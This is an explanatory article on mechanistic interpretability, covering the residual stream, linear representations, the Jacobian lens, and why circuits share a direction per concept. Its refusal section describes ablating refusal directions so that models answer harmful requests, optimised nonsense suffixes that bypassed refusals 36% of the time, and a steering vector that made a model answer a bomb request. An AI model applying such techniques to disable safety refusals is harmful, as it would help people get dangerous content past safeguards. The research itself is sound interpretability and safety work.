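# Why many circuits in a language model come to share one direction per concept

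## How circuits pass concepts through a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design that turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer until it can be used to predict the next token. The network learns the rules for these revisions during training, which gradually adjusts its billions of weights to improve its predictions.

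Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, have repeatedly observed that a concept such as "basketball" seems to have its own direction in the space of the network's internal vectors. Many parts of the network add that direction, many others respond to it, and it partly lines up with the vector the model uses to output the word "basketball". No engineer arranged this, and it is not obvious why training should. Understanding the puzzle requires knowing how the parts of a transformer communicate.

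### The residual stream

At every token position the transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. The stream starts as a vector that stands for the current token. Each layer then has two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. No block replaces what was there before. After ℓ layers the stream is therefore a running total, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out as

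h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the starting vector, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the vectors that the two blocks of layer k added. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each block uses it. Apart from a varying scale factor, that step folds into the neighbouring weights, and it makes no difference to the argument.)

Components read from the stream by taking inner products and write to it by adding vectors. For example, an MLP neuron has a reading vector r and a writing vector w, each with as many entries as the stream vector h. The neuron multiplies r and h entry by entry and sums the products, which gives the inner product ⟨r, h⟩. It then adds a constant, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the original transformer, one that turns negative values into zero), and adds w, scaled by the result, to the stream. An MLP block consists of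 thousands of these neurons working in parallel.

Attention heads read and write too, but they carry information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" from the stream at the current position and a "key" from the stream at that position and at each earlier one. The inner products of the query and keys determine how much weight each position gets. The head then reads from the streams at those positions in proportion to the weights, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. As Elhage and colleagues stress, where a head reads is determined separately from what it copies, with different weight matrices for each. Each head handles only a small slice of the stream at a time, often 64 or 128 dimensions. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add up.

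A neuron in layer 5 with writing vector w adds its output to the sum. Unless a component in between cancels that output, a neuron in layer 20 with reading vector r receives it multiplied by ⟨r, w⟩. Elhage and colleagues call such products "virtual weights" because they act like direct connections between layers, even distant ones. If r and w have length one, the full signal arrives when they point the same way, half arrives when they are 60 degrees apart, and none arrives when they are at right angles, however strong the signal.

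A writer of a concept is a component that adds it to the residual stream, and a reader is a component whose behaviour depends on the concept being there. The two can only work together if their vectors match.

### Circuits

A circuit is a set of attention heads and MLP neurons that together carry out one computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, where the nodes are components or features and the edges are flows of information between them.

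The textbook example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If a text has contained "A B C" and now reads "A B" again, the circuit raises the probability of "C". It needs two attention heads in different layers. At each position, the earlier head writes which token came just before. The later head attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. The two heads are connected only through the directions in which the first head writes, so the circuit works only if the second head's keys pick up those directions.

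Channels of this kind exist in real language models. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes a mechanism in two models that suppresses selected items from a list in the context. Earlier layers write the relevant features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them. One important subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has three dimensions.

### Concepts as directions

If circuits read the residual stream using inner products, a concept is easiest to read when it always appears as the same vector, scaled up or down. This is the idea behind the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction φ, that the residual stream h is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, and that the inner product ⟨φ, h⟩ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding more of φ to the stream should then push the model's behaviour towards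 the concept.

Concepts are described as directions because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. "Basketball" could therefore lie along any direction in the stream. Inside an MLP, the neurons do form special axes, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

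Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of all concepts, from a weak one, in which they suit only some. There is decent evidence for the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in a model's activations, and researchers can change a model's behaviour in targeted ways by adding a single vector. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues therefore call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. This is enough to make sense of a "basketball" direction, but it doesn't guarantee that every concept has one.

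A space with d dimensions has only d directions that are all at right angles to each other, and a language model has to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models do this by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This causes interference, so a circuit that reads "basketball" also picks up a faint signal from every other concept whose direction partly overlaps with it. The interference stays small as long as only a few concepts are active at once. The stream's dimensions are in high demand because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons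 respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues note that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every concept.

### From the stream to words

After the last layer, the model turns the final residual stream vector into a prediction using the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is its token's output embedding, and the inner product of that row with the final residual stream is the token's score, or logit. The model's last step therefore also reads from the residual stream, with one reading vector per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. A token that scores two points higher than another is about 7.4 times as likely, since e² is about 7.4.

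Output embeddings are also crowded. The largest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, so it has about 31 output embeddings per dimension, not counting concepts that aren't words.

In 2020, *interpreting GPT*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, which applies a model's unembedding matrix to its intermediate layers. The matrix is normally applied only at the end of the model, but it can be applied at any layer because the stream has the same number of dimensions throughout. In GPT-2, the lens gave nonsense or shallow guesses in the early layers and increasingly sensible ones later. For example, when GPT-2 processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and reached "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" as an early guess and only later the correct "oregressive". The post notes that this method was not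 guaranteed to work. A model could perform exactly the same computation with every layer rotating the vectors it received, and applying the unembedding matrix to the intermediate layers would then produce nonsense.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT Neo, and suggests that a feature may have different representations at different layers. As *U-Space* (2026) notes in a comparison of lenses, the logit lens treats all the remaining layers as if they did nothing.

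The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces that assumption with a measurement. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask what happens to the final stream if one changes the stream at layer ℓ by a tiny amount. For a small enough change the answer is a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries give the change in each final coordinate per unit of change in each coordinate at layer ℓ. Because attention carries information forward, a change at position t can affect the final stream at t and at every later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of these, and over a thousand prompts that resemble training text:

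J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The lens multiplies a layer's stream by J_ℓ, then applies the model's usual normalisation, unembedding and softmax. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one per token and layer. For example, the J-lens vector for "basketball" at layer 30 is the direction that, averaged over contexts, most directly makes the model more likely to output "basketball", either immediately or later in the text. One can also think of it as the output embedding of "basketball" mapped back through the average effect of the remaining layers.

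The J-lens averages Jacobians over many contexts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the way the current sentence uses the concept. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows what remains after averaging. The strength with which J_ℓ passes on a direction is the product of how large the direction's effects are, how consistent they are across later positions, and how well they agree between contexts. If a direction pushes the output one way in one context and the opposite way in another, its effects cancel out. The paper also warns that an average of Jacobians need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians. A J-lens vector therefore describes a tendency, and a particular sentence may depart from it.

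There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so combining enough of them can produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space covers only part of what a model represents, under a tenth of the variance at any layer. It is also limited by the vocabulary, because a concept that takes several tokens to spell has no J-lens vector of its own.

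### Looking up basketball

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects invited responses to the J-lens paper. In his response, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, combines these ideas using the fragment "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a good model continues with "basketball".

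At the token "Jordan", the residual stream contains the sum of a vector for the current token and a vector indicating that the previous token was "Michael". MLP neurons use this combination as a key. Suppose for simplicity that a neuron's reading vector has an inner product of 1 with each of these vectors and that its bias is −1.5. The total is 0.5 when both vectors are present, so the neuron fires, but −0.5 when only one is, which the nonlinear function turns into zero. The neuron therefore doesn't fire on "Michael Jackson" or "the river Jordan". The neurons that do fire write what the model has stored about Michael Jordan into the stream, including "basketball" and "Chicago".

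A transformer of this kind has no access to later tokens, so at "Jordan" nothing yet indicates that the sentence will need a sport, and the next token is very unlikely to be "basketball". The lookup adds a range of facts to the stream, where they stay available. Four tokens later, at "of", an attention head can copy the relevant fact to that position, where the output embedding of "basketball" reads it. The J-lens covers later positions as well as the current one because the effect of "basketball" at "Jordan" mostly appears later.

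In a different text, other circuits could have used the same fact, that Jordan played basketball. Nanda gives the example of a news article about Jordan, in which references to basketball stadiums become more likely. Other neurons respond to other players, and they also have to write "basketball" in a form that later components can read.

Each of these writers and readers has its own vectors, in its own layer, and all the vectors start out random. The stream has no slot for basketball, and by the rotation argument no direction in it is better suited to the concept than any other. A model could write "basketball" in one direction for Michael Jordan and in another for LeBron James, as long as every reader could detect both. Nothing in the architecture makes separate circuits use the same direction for the same concept, so there must be another reason why many of them do.

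## What it means for a concept to have one direction

"Basketball has its own direction" sounds like one claim, but it combines several, and a model could satisfy some of them without the others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about steering, the practice of changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. A direction can represent a feature in a series of ever stronger senses, and steering often works when only some of them hold. To explain why circuits share directions, one has to keep six claims apart:

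1. One can decode the concept linearly. Some fixed vector has a high inner product with the residual stream when the concept is present and a low one when it is absent.
2. The writers agree. All the components that add the concept add vectors pointing the same way.
3. The readers agree. All the components that depend on the concept respond to the same direction.
4. The direction holds across contexts, so "basketball" looks the same in a biography of Michael Jordan as in a list of school sports.
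5. The direction holds across layers.
6. The direction lines up with the output embedding of the matching word.

A linear classifier can decode a concept even when circuits write it in different directions. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional residual stream, the neurons that recognise Michael Jordan write "basketball" as (1, 0) and the neurons that recognise LeBron James write it as (0, 1). These directions are at right angles, but the vector (1, 1) has an inner product of 1 with both, so a linear classifier that uses it would decode "basketball" without error. A successful classifier is therefore weak evidence that circuits share a direction.

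Readers can also have different vectors. Suppose every writer uses (1, 0), one reader has the vector (1, 0.5), and another has (1, −2). Both readers receive a signal of 1, although their vectors are at right angles. The difference only matters once something else writes to the second coordinate.

In his response in Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda claims that a widely used concept should have one consistent direction per layer, which circuits write to and read from. A direction is canonical in this sense if the circuits that write the concept and those that read it use the same direction across contexts. The direction may still drift from layer to layer, and Nanda treats the link to the output embedding as a separate puzzle.

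The J-lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cannot by itself show whether a concept has one direction. It averages over contexts, so it would produce a single vector per token and layer even if every context used a different direction.

### Rotating every weight

A direction is canonical only relative to the other parts of the same model. The table illustrates this with a writer w, a reader r and an output embedding u in a two-dimensional stream, leaving aside the details of normalisation. It shows the effect of rotating all three by 90 degrees, and the effect of stretching the first axis instead.

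| | Original | All rotated by 90° | First axis stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer w | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Reader r | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Output embedding u | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| Signal ⟨r, w⟩ | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Signal ⟨u, w⟩ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Angle between r and w | 16° | 16° | 23° |

The rotation changes every vector, but the reader receives the same signal and the word gets the same score. The same holds for a full-sized stream, as long as everything that reads from or writes to it rotates too. Rotating only the writer would break the connection by reducing the signal from 0.96 to −0.28.

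In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a trained model with 200 million parameters, whose normalisation step they had modified to treat all directions alike, and applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model's test loss, about 3.02, barely changed. Training the same model from a different seed changed the loss far more.

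So we can ask whether the other writers also use (0.6, 0.8) for "basketball", and how the readers and the output embedding lie relative to it, but the direction isn't right or wrong by itself. Likewise, two separately trained models may differ by a rotation, so we can't compare their directions coordinate by coordinate.

Stretching an axis, as in the last column of the table, also preserves every signal, as long as the readers shrink along that axis by the same factor that the writers grow. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, at the final step of a model, matching linear changes to the final stream and the output embeddings leave the predicted probabilities unchanged. But the stretch in the table increases the angle between w and r from 16 to 23 degrees, and angles between writers can change much more. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at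 right angles, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are only 53 degrees apart.

Whether two writers "nearly agree" therefore depends on which changes of coordinates we treat as harmless. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. In a real transformer, normalisation gives some reason to treat angles as meaningful, because it divides the stream by its length, which a rotation preserves and a stretch does not. Writers that are exactly parallel also stay parallel under any stretch. But a stretch can change a cosine similarity of 0.6 (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 at right angles), so a reported value like this is weaker evidence of agreement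 than it looks.

### Special axes are a different matter

In real models, some coordinates of the stream stand out, though by the rotation argument none should. If the argument held, a feature of length 1 in a stream with 1,280 coordinates would have a component of about 1/√1280, or 0.03, along each one. But Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any others, and Elhage and colleagues counted 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer of their own 1,280-dimensional model. When training makes the coordinate axes special in this way, researchers say the stream has a privileged basis.

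Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause of the outliers by elimination. They first changed the normalisation step to treat all directions alike, but the outliers remained. They then trained a model with a different random rotation at every point where a component reads or writes, so that no two layers worked in the same coordinates. This model performed as well as the ordinary one, and the outliers almost disappeared. That left Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights in training, as the main candidate. Adam scales the update to each weight by that weight's past gradients, so its behaviour depends on the choice of axes.

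Caples and Neuhaus tested the suspicion in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient regardless of the choice of axes. They then measured excess kurtosis, a statistic that is about zero when no coordinate stands out. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent, though Adam reached the same loss in about a sixteenth of the steps.

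Whether a model has a privileged basis is independent of whether its concepts have canonical directions. The direction for "basketball" can run at a slant to all 1,280 axes and still be the one that every writer and reader uses. A model can also have outlier coordinates while its circuits use different directions for "basketball". In the model with random rotations, the layers had no axes in common and learned to communicate just as well, so shared axes are probably not what lets components settle on a shared direction. This evidence is only suggestive, because Elhage and colleagues measured the model's overall performance and the sizes of its activations, not the directions of particular concepts.

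### Detecting a concept and inserting it

So far we have assumed that nothing else overlaps with "basketball". The ideal reader's vector points the same way as the writer's only if that is true.

Suppose "basketball" adds b = (1, 0) to a two-dimensional stream and "Chicago" adds c = (0.6, 0.8). Each mention of Chicago raises both coordinates, so they are correlated across many texts. A reader that takes the dot product of the stream with b gets 1 for basketball, but also 0.6 for Chicago. Only Chicago changes the second coordinate, so a reader can use it to cancel Chicago's contribution to the first. The dot product with r = (1, −0.75) is still 1 for b, but it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for c. So r detects basketball without interference from Chicago, and it points 37 degrees away from b.

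To insert basketball, on the other hand, one should add b. Since r = 1.56b − 0.94c, adding r would insert about one and a half units of basketball and remove almost a full unit of Chicago. Ablating r, which deletes the part of the stream along r, can also change the amount of Chicago. If the stream contains one unit of basketball and nothing else, ablating r leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 units of Chicago.

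In general, if a concept shifts the average activation by δ, and everything else varies with covariance matrix Σ, the best linear detector for the concept points along Σ⁻¹δ. This is a standard result in statistics, and it assumes the variation is roughly bell-shaped. The vector to add to insert the concept is δ. The two directions are the same only in special cases, such as when everything else varies equally in all directions.

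Theorists now build this distinction into their definitions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives each feature a representation vector, which the model adds to its activations, and a separate probe vector, which recovers the feature. In the paper's example, which has the same structure as the one above, the probe for "cat" is at right angles to the representation of "happy", and the probe for "happy" is at right angles to the representation of "cat", but the two representations are not at right angles to each other. Park, Choe and Veitch had already defined the linear representation hypothesis in two ways in 2024. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), one definition corresponds to probing and the other to steering, and the "causal inner product", a different way of measuring lengths and angles, unifies them.

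In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) go further and describe the usual way of steering a model as a type mismatch. Researchers often train a probe to detect a concept and then add the probe's vector to the activations. But a probe is an operation on activations, not an activation itself. The table's stretched column shows the difference, because the change of coordinates that doubles the writer's first entry halves the reader's.

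Their alternative, dual steering, changes the activation that goes into the softmax. This activation determines a probability for every token, and therefore an average of the output embeddings weighted by those probabilities. Dual steering moves this average along the probe's vector, then finds the activation that produces the new average. Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with the same probe reading, this one changes the predicted probabilities least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another).

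One experiment applied both methods to Google's Gemma-3-4B, using a probe for third-person verbs and a sentence that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering eventually did the same, but in the process it gave a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to". The proof covers only vectors that feed directly into a softmax, so it doesn't automatically apply to the middle layers.

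A concept has a canonical direction if the circuits that write it use the same vector and each circuit that reads it responds strongly to that vector. The readers' vectors can differ from the writers' vector and from each other, because each reader may need a correction to avoid responding to overlapping concepts. If "basketball" overlaps only slightly with every concept that tends to occur alongside it, the correction is small and the reading and writing directions are nearly the same.

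A J-lens vector is an average gradient that measures how strongly the later layers respond to each direction, so it is a detecting vector. But the definition of the J-space treats activations as sums of J-lens vectors, as if these were the vectors added by the circuits that write the concept. Using them both ways is reasonable only to the extent that the detecting and writing directions match. Nanda expects errors in the J-lens to matter more for interventions than for reading. A slightly wrong vector can still reveal what the model is representing, but ablating it removes only part of the concept, and a stronger intervention to compensate also adds more of the error.

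### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts do not seem to fit on a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such concepts using sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of feature directions and represent each activation with only a few of them. If a concept occupies a plane, an autoencoder should cover it with many directions that are close together. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar dictionary directions into clusters and examined the activations that each cluster reconstructs.

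Any two concepts span a plane, so a test is needed to find planes that don't simply combine two separate features. "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, such as different breeds of dog. Among 1,000 clusters of features in GPT-2, those for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score of irreducibility. In each, the values lie in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also has circles for days and months.

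Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. (GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.) They then replaced the position on the circle with that of a different day and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the activation to other points in the plane, including points inside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

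If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, neighboring days are about 51 degrees apart. A circuit that reads along Monday's direction gets 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and −0.90 for Thursday. A threshold between 0.62 and 1 picks out Monday, but Sunday also gives 0.62, so this reading doesn't distinguish Sunday from Tuesday. No other single direction can separate all seven days while preserving their order around the week, so a circuit that adds two days needs both coordinates.

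For "day of the week", the circle counts against the claims that one vector decodes the concept and that all readers use one vector, but it has little effect on the other claims. No evidence suggests that different writers put the days on different circles, and the plane that Engels and colleagues found at layer 8 of Mistral also worked for interventions at layer 6. They describe the features as linear, meaning that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but not one-dimensional. One could replace the canonical direction with a canonical plane and still ask why circuits share it.

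It's unclear how common such cases are. Engels and colleagues found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether that was because few exist or because their method misses them. Their test for reducibility is purely statistical, so it doesn't show how a model uses a feature.

### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

In summer 2024 a researcher found what looks like much stronger evidence against the idea that a concept has one direction. Adding a certain vector at layer 8 of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, made the model answer in Python, even when the prompt asked for help building a bomb. The researcher then used gradient descent to look for a second vector at right angles to the first that produced the same activations at layer 16, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. More than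 800 of these vectors made the model write code.

If successful steering were enough to show that a vector is the concept's direction, "code" would have over 800 directions, all at right angles to each other. But many of these vectors could work because each has a small component along a single effective direction d. The squared cosines between d and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so the typical cosine for 800 vectors is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, so each could still contribute about 0.7 units of d. The original would contribute the same amount with a cosine of 0.1. On this account, the later layers largely ignore the rest of each vector.

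The account also predicts that the new vectors should stop working when shortened to length 7, and the model did go back to refusing, but another of its predictions failed. Averaging several of the vectors should preserve their common component along d while the rest partly cancels, so the average of the first 20 should still produce code. It produced an ordinary refusal, and the model wrote code again only when the averages were scaled back up. The layers between 8 and 16 are not linear, and adding a vector of length 20 may well take the stream outside the range where a simple sum of effects is a good description.

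The experiment shows that readers can respond to many inserted vectors, but it provides little evidence about whether writers agree. The model could keep many copies of a very common concept and use whichever one interferes least with the rest of the stream, which would contradict the claim that writers agree. But 800 copies seems far more than such a scheme would need, and the experiment contains no evidence that the model ever writes along any of these vectors. The obvious test is to let the model generate code normally and check whether the vectors appear in the stream. Without that test, the result mainly undermines the tempting inference from "adding this vector causes the behaviour" to "this is the direction the model uses".

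### Refusal

For refusal, there is evidence about what models do on their own. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. They obtained it by subtracting the average residual stream on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Ablating this direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

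Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent. They rewarded a direction when ablating it made the model answer harmful requests and when adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They penalised it when ablating it changed the answers to harmless requests. They then looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal, where a cone is the set of all sums of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative coefficients. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension than the smaller ones.

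A single reading vector r could account for part of this. If r triggers refusal, then adding any vector less than 90 degrees from r will trigger it, given enough strength, so we would expect to find a cone by adding vectors. Ablation is a stricter test. If five perpendicular directions are at equal angles to r, ablating one of them removes only a fifth of a signal that lies along r. We would then expect the directions to work less well as the cone gains dimensions, and Wollschläger and colleagues observed this.

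Their next result is harder to explain this way. Ablating one of two perpendicular directions often weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that are "representationally independent", meaning that ablating either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They found several that still controlled refusal, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them at once made the model comply more often, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the original mean-difference direction. Ablating mean-difference directions from several layers brought no such gain.

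Wollschläger and colleagues also checked whether text alone can move the stream along such a direction, which nobody had done for the code-writing vectors. They optimised nonsense suffixes to suppress the first independent direction, and prompts with these suffixes got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. For refusal, then, it is in doubt whether the circuits that write to the stream agree on one direction, and whether the circuits that read from it do. The main weakness is that the search aimed for the same target answers every time, which they acknowledge may limit how distinct the mechanisms they found are.

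Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether refusal has the same direction across contexts. They sorted prompts into 11 sets, such as hate speech, requests with missing information, and requests for things a language model can't do, and computed a mean-difference direction for each. In Gemma-2-9B, cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, with some producing appeals to policy and others requests for clarification.

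A cosine of 0.5 would result if each direction were an equal mix of a shared component and a component of its own. Joad and colleagues' other results are consistent with this. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a core of features active in many kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of specialised ones. Ablating the direction for safety refusals almost eliminated those refusals, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of the prompts with missing information or impossible demands. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed every kind of refusal. The different kinds of refusal thus seem to share a direction only in part, and the claim that writers agree across contexts seems to hold only to that extent. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports similar evidence from mistaken refusals of harmless requests. The activations for these mistaken refusals spread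 over more dimensions than those for justified refusals, and their direction differs from the general refusal direction.

A defender of one direction per concept can reply that "refusal" covers more than one concept. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, from a direction for refusal, a few tokens later. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. If a model distinguishes harmfulness from refusal, it should have a direction for each. The same may be true of declining to help with a crime and pointing out that a question is incomplete.

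This is a fair reply, but if every second direction counts as a second concept, no measurement could ever count against the claim. We therefore have to define the concept beforehand, by something other than the directions. "Basketball" is better suited to this than "refusal" because it has a word with its own output embedding, and we can list the facts and contexts that involve it before looking inside the model.

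## The argument from reuse

Nanda's first explanation for shared directions is that they are efficient. In his response in Dehaene and colleagues, he compares a model to a well-organised computer program, whose modules communicate through clear interfaces so that each can work with all the others. His argument takes only a few sentences, and it rests on four premises:

1. Many circuits produce the same concept.
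2. Many circuits use that concept.
3. If they all use one direction, any writer can serve any reader.
4. Training tends to produce models that are efficient in this way.

If all four hold, a widely used concept should have one direction per layer. Nanda calls this arrangement "pretty efficient" but grants that a model could work differently, and he exempts concepts that pass only between two specific circuits.

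### What sharing saves

Suppose ten components write "basketball", one for each of ten players, and ten others read it. If each writer used a separate direction for each reader, the model would need up to 100 matched pairs of vectors. With one shared direction, each of the 20 components only has to match that direction.

This count doesn't account for each neuron having only one writing vector and one reading vector. To serve ten private links, a writer has to add ten directions at once, and a reader has to respond to ten. If all 100 directions are at right angles, each writer shares only one direction with each reader, so most of what it writes has no effect on that reader. In an intermediate arrangement, each writer has its own direction and each reader responds to all ten. The table compares the three arrangements. The last column gives the smallest possible sum of the squared lengths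 of all 20 vectors when every writer sends every reader a signal of 1.

| Arrangement | Directions used | Signal between vectors of length 1 | Total squared length for a signal of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per link | 100 | 0.10 | 200 |
| One direction per writer | 10 | 0.32 | 63 |
| One shared direction | 1 | 1.00 | 20 |

A model can make up for a weak signal with longer vectors, but a longer reading vector also picks up more interference from unrelated concepts. Sharing one direction per concept avoids this and leaves more room in a crowded residual stream. It doesn't reduce the number of weights, since a neuron's vectors have the same number of entries whatever their values.

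The larger benefit may be that the model has less to learn. If the training text introduces an eleventh player, the neurons that recognise him only have to write the shared direction for all ten readers to respond, including readers that no text about him has ever involved. With private links, the model could learn to connect him to basketball stadiums only from texts that involve both. Sharing should therefore improve predictions about rare combinations.

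One drawback of a shared direction is that it doesn't indicate which component wrote it, so a circuit that depends on where "basketball" came from has to get that information from elsewhere in the residual stream.

### Swapping France for China

The premise that many circuits use the same concept is the easiest to test. If they all read one vector, replacing that vector should change all their outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes such a test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how much of the J-lens vectors for "France" and "China" the residual stream contained, then exchanged the two amounts. They left everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged, and made the same swap at every token position across a band of middle layers.

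With this swap in place, the model gave the answers for China when prompted about the capital, language and continent of France. Gurnee and colleagues then tried four categories of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions for each and 12 swaps per question. The model's top prediction was the answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

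An arbitrary vector would almost never produce the right answers about China, so even 40% is good evidence that several circuits read the same vector. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and they tended to fail where the stream had contained little of the original J-lens vector. The model may handle small numbers without any shared direction, or it may have shared directions for them that the J-lens misses.

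The word "France" appears in these prompts, so they provide little evidence about whether different circuits write a concept along the same direction. Another set of prompts only implies the concept. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first infer that the animal is a spider. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

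Gurnee and colleagues also built a vector for each implied concept without using the J-lens. They averaged the stream over prompts that hinted at the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. Swapping only the part of these vectors that a few J-lens vectors could reproduce changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Different clues presumably involve different writers. If each writer had its own direction, the average would contain little of the direction used in any one prompt, and the swap should mostly fail. The result is therefore indirect evidence that writers share a direction, at least partly.

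Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these results could have a simpler explanation, in which "Paris" is roughly a general "Frenchness" direction plus a "capital city" direction. Swapping "France" would then change the answer directly, without any circuit looking up a capital. They compared swaps of the implied concept with swaps of the answer itself. Swaps of the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that later circuits use the concept to find the answer.

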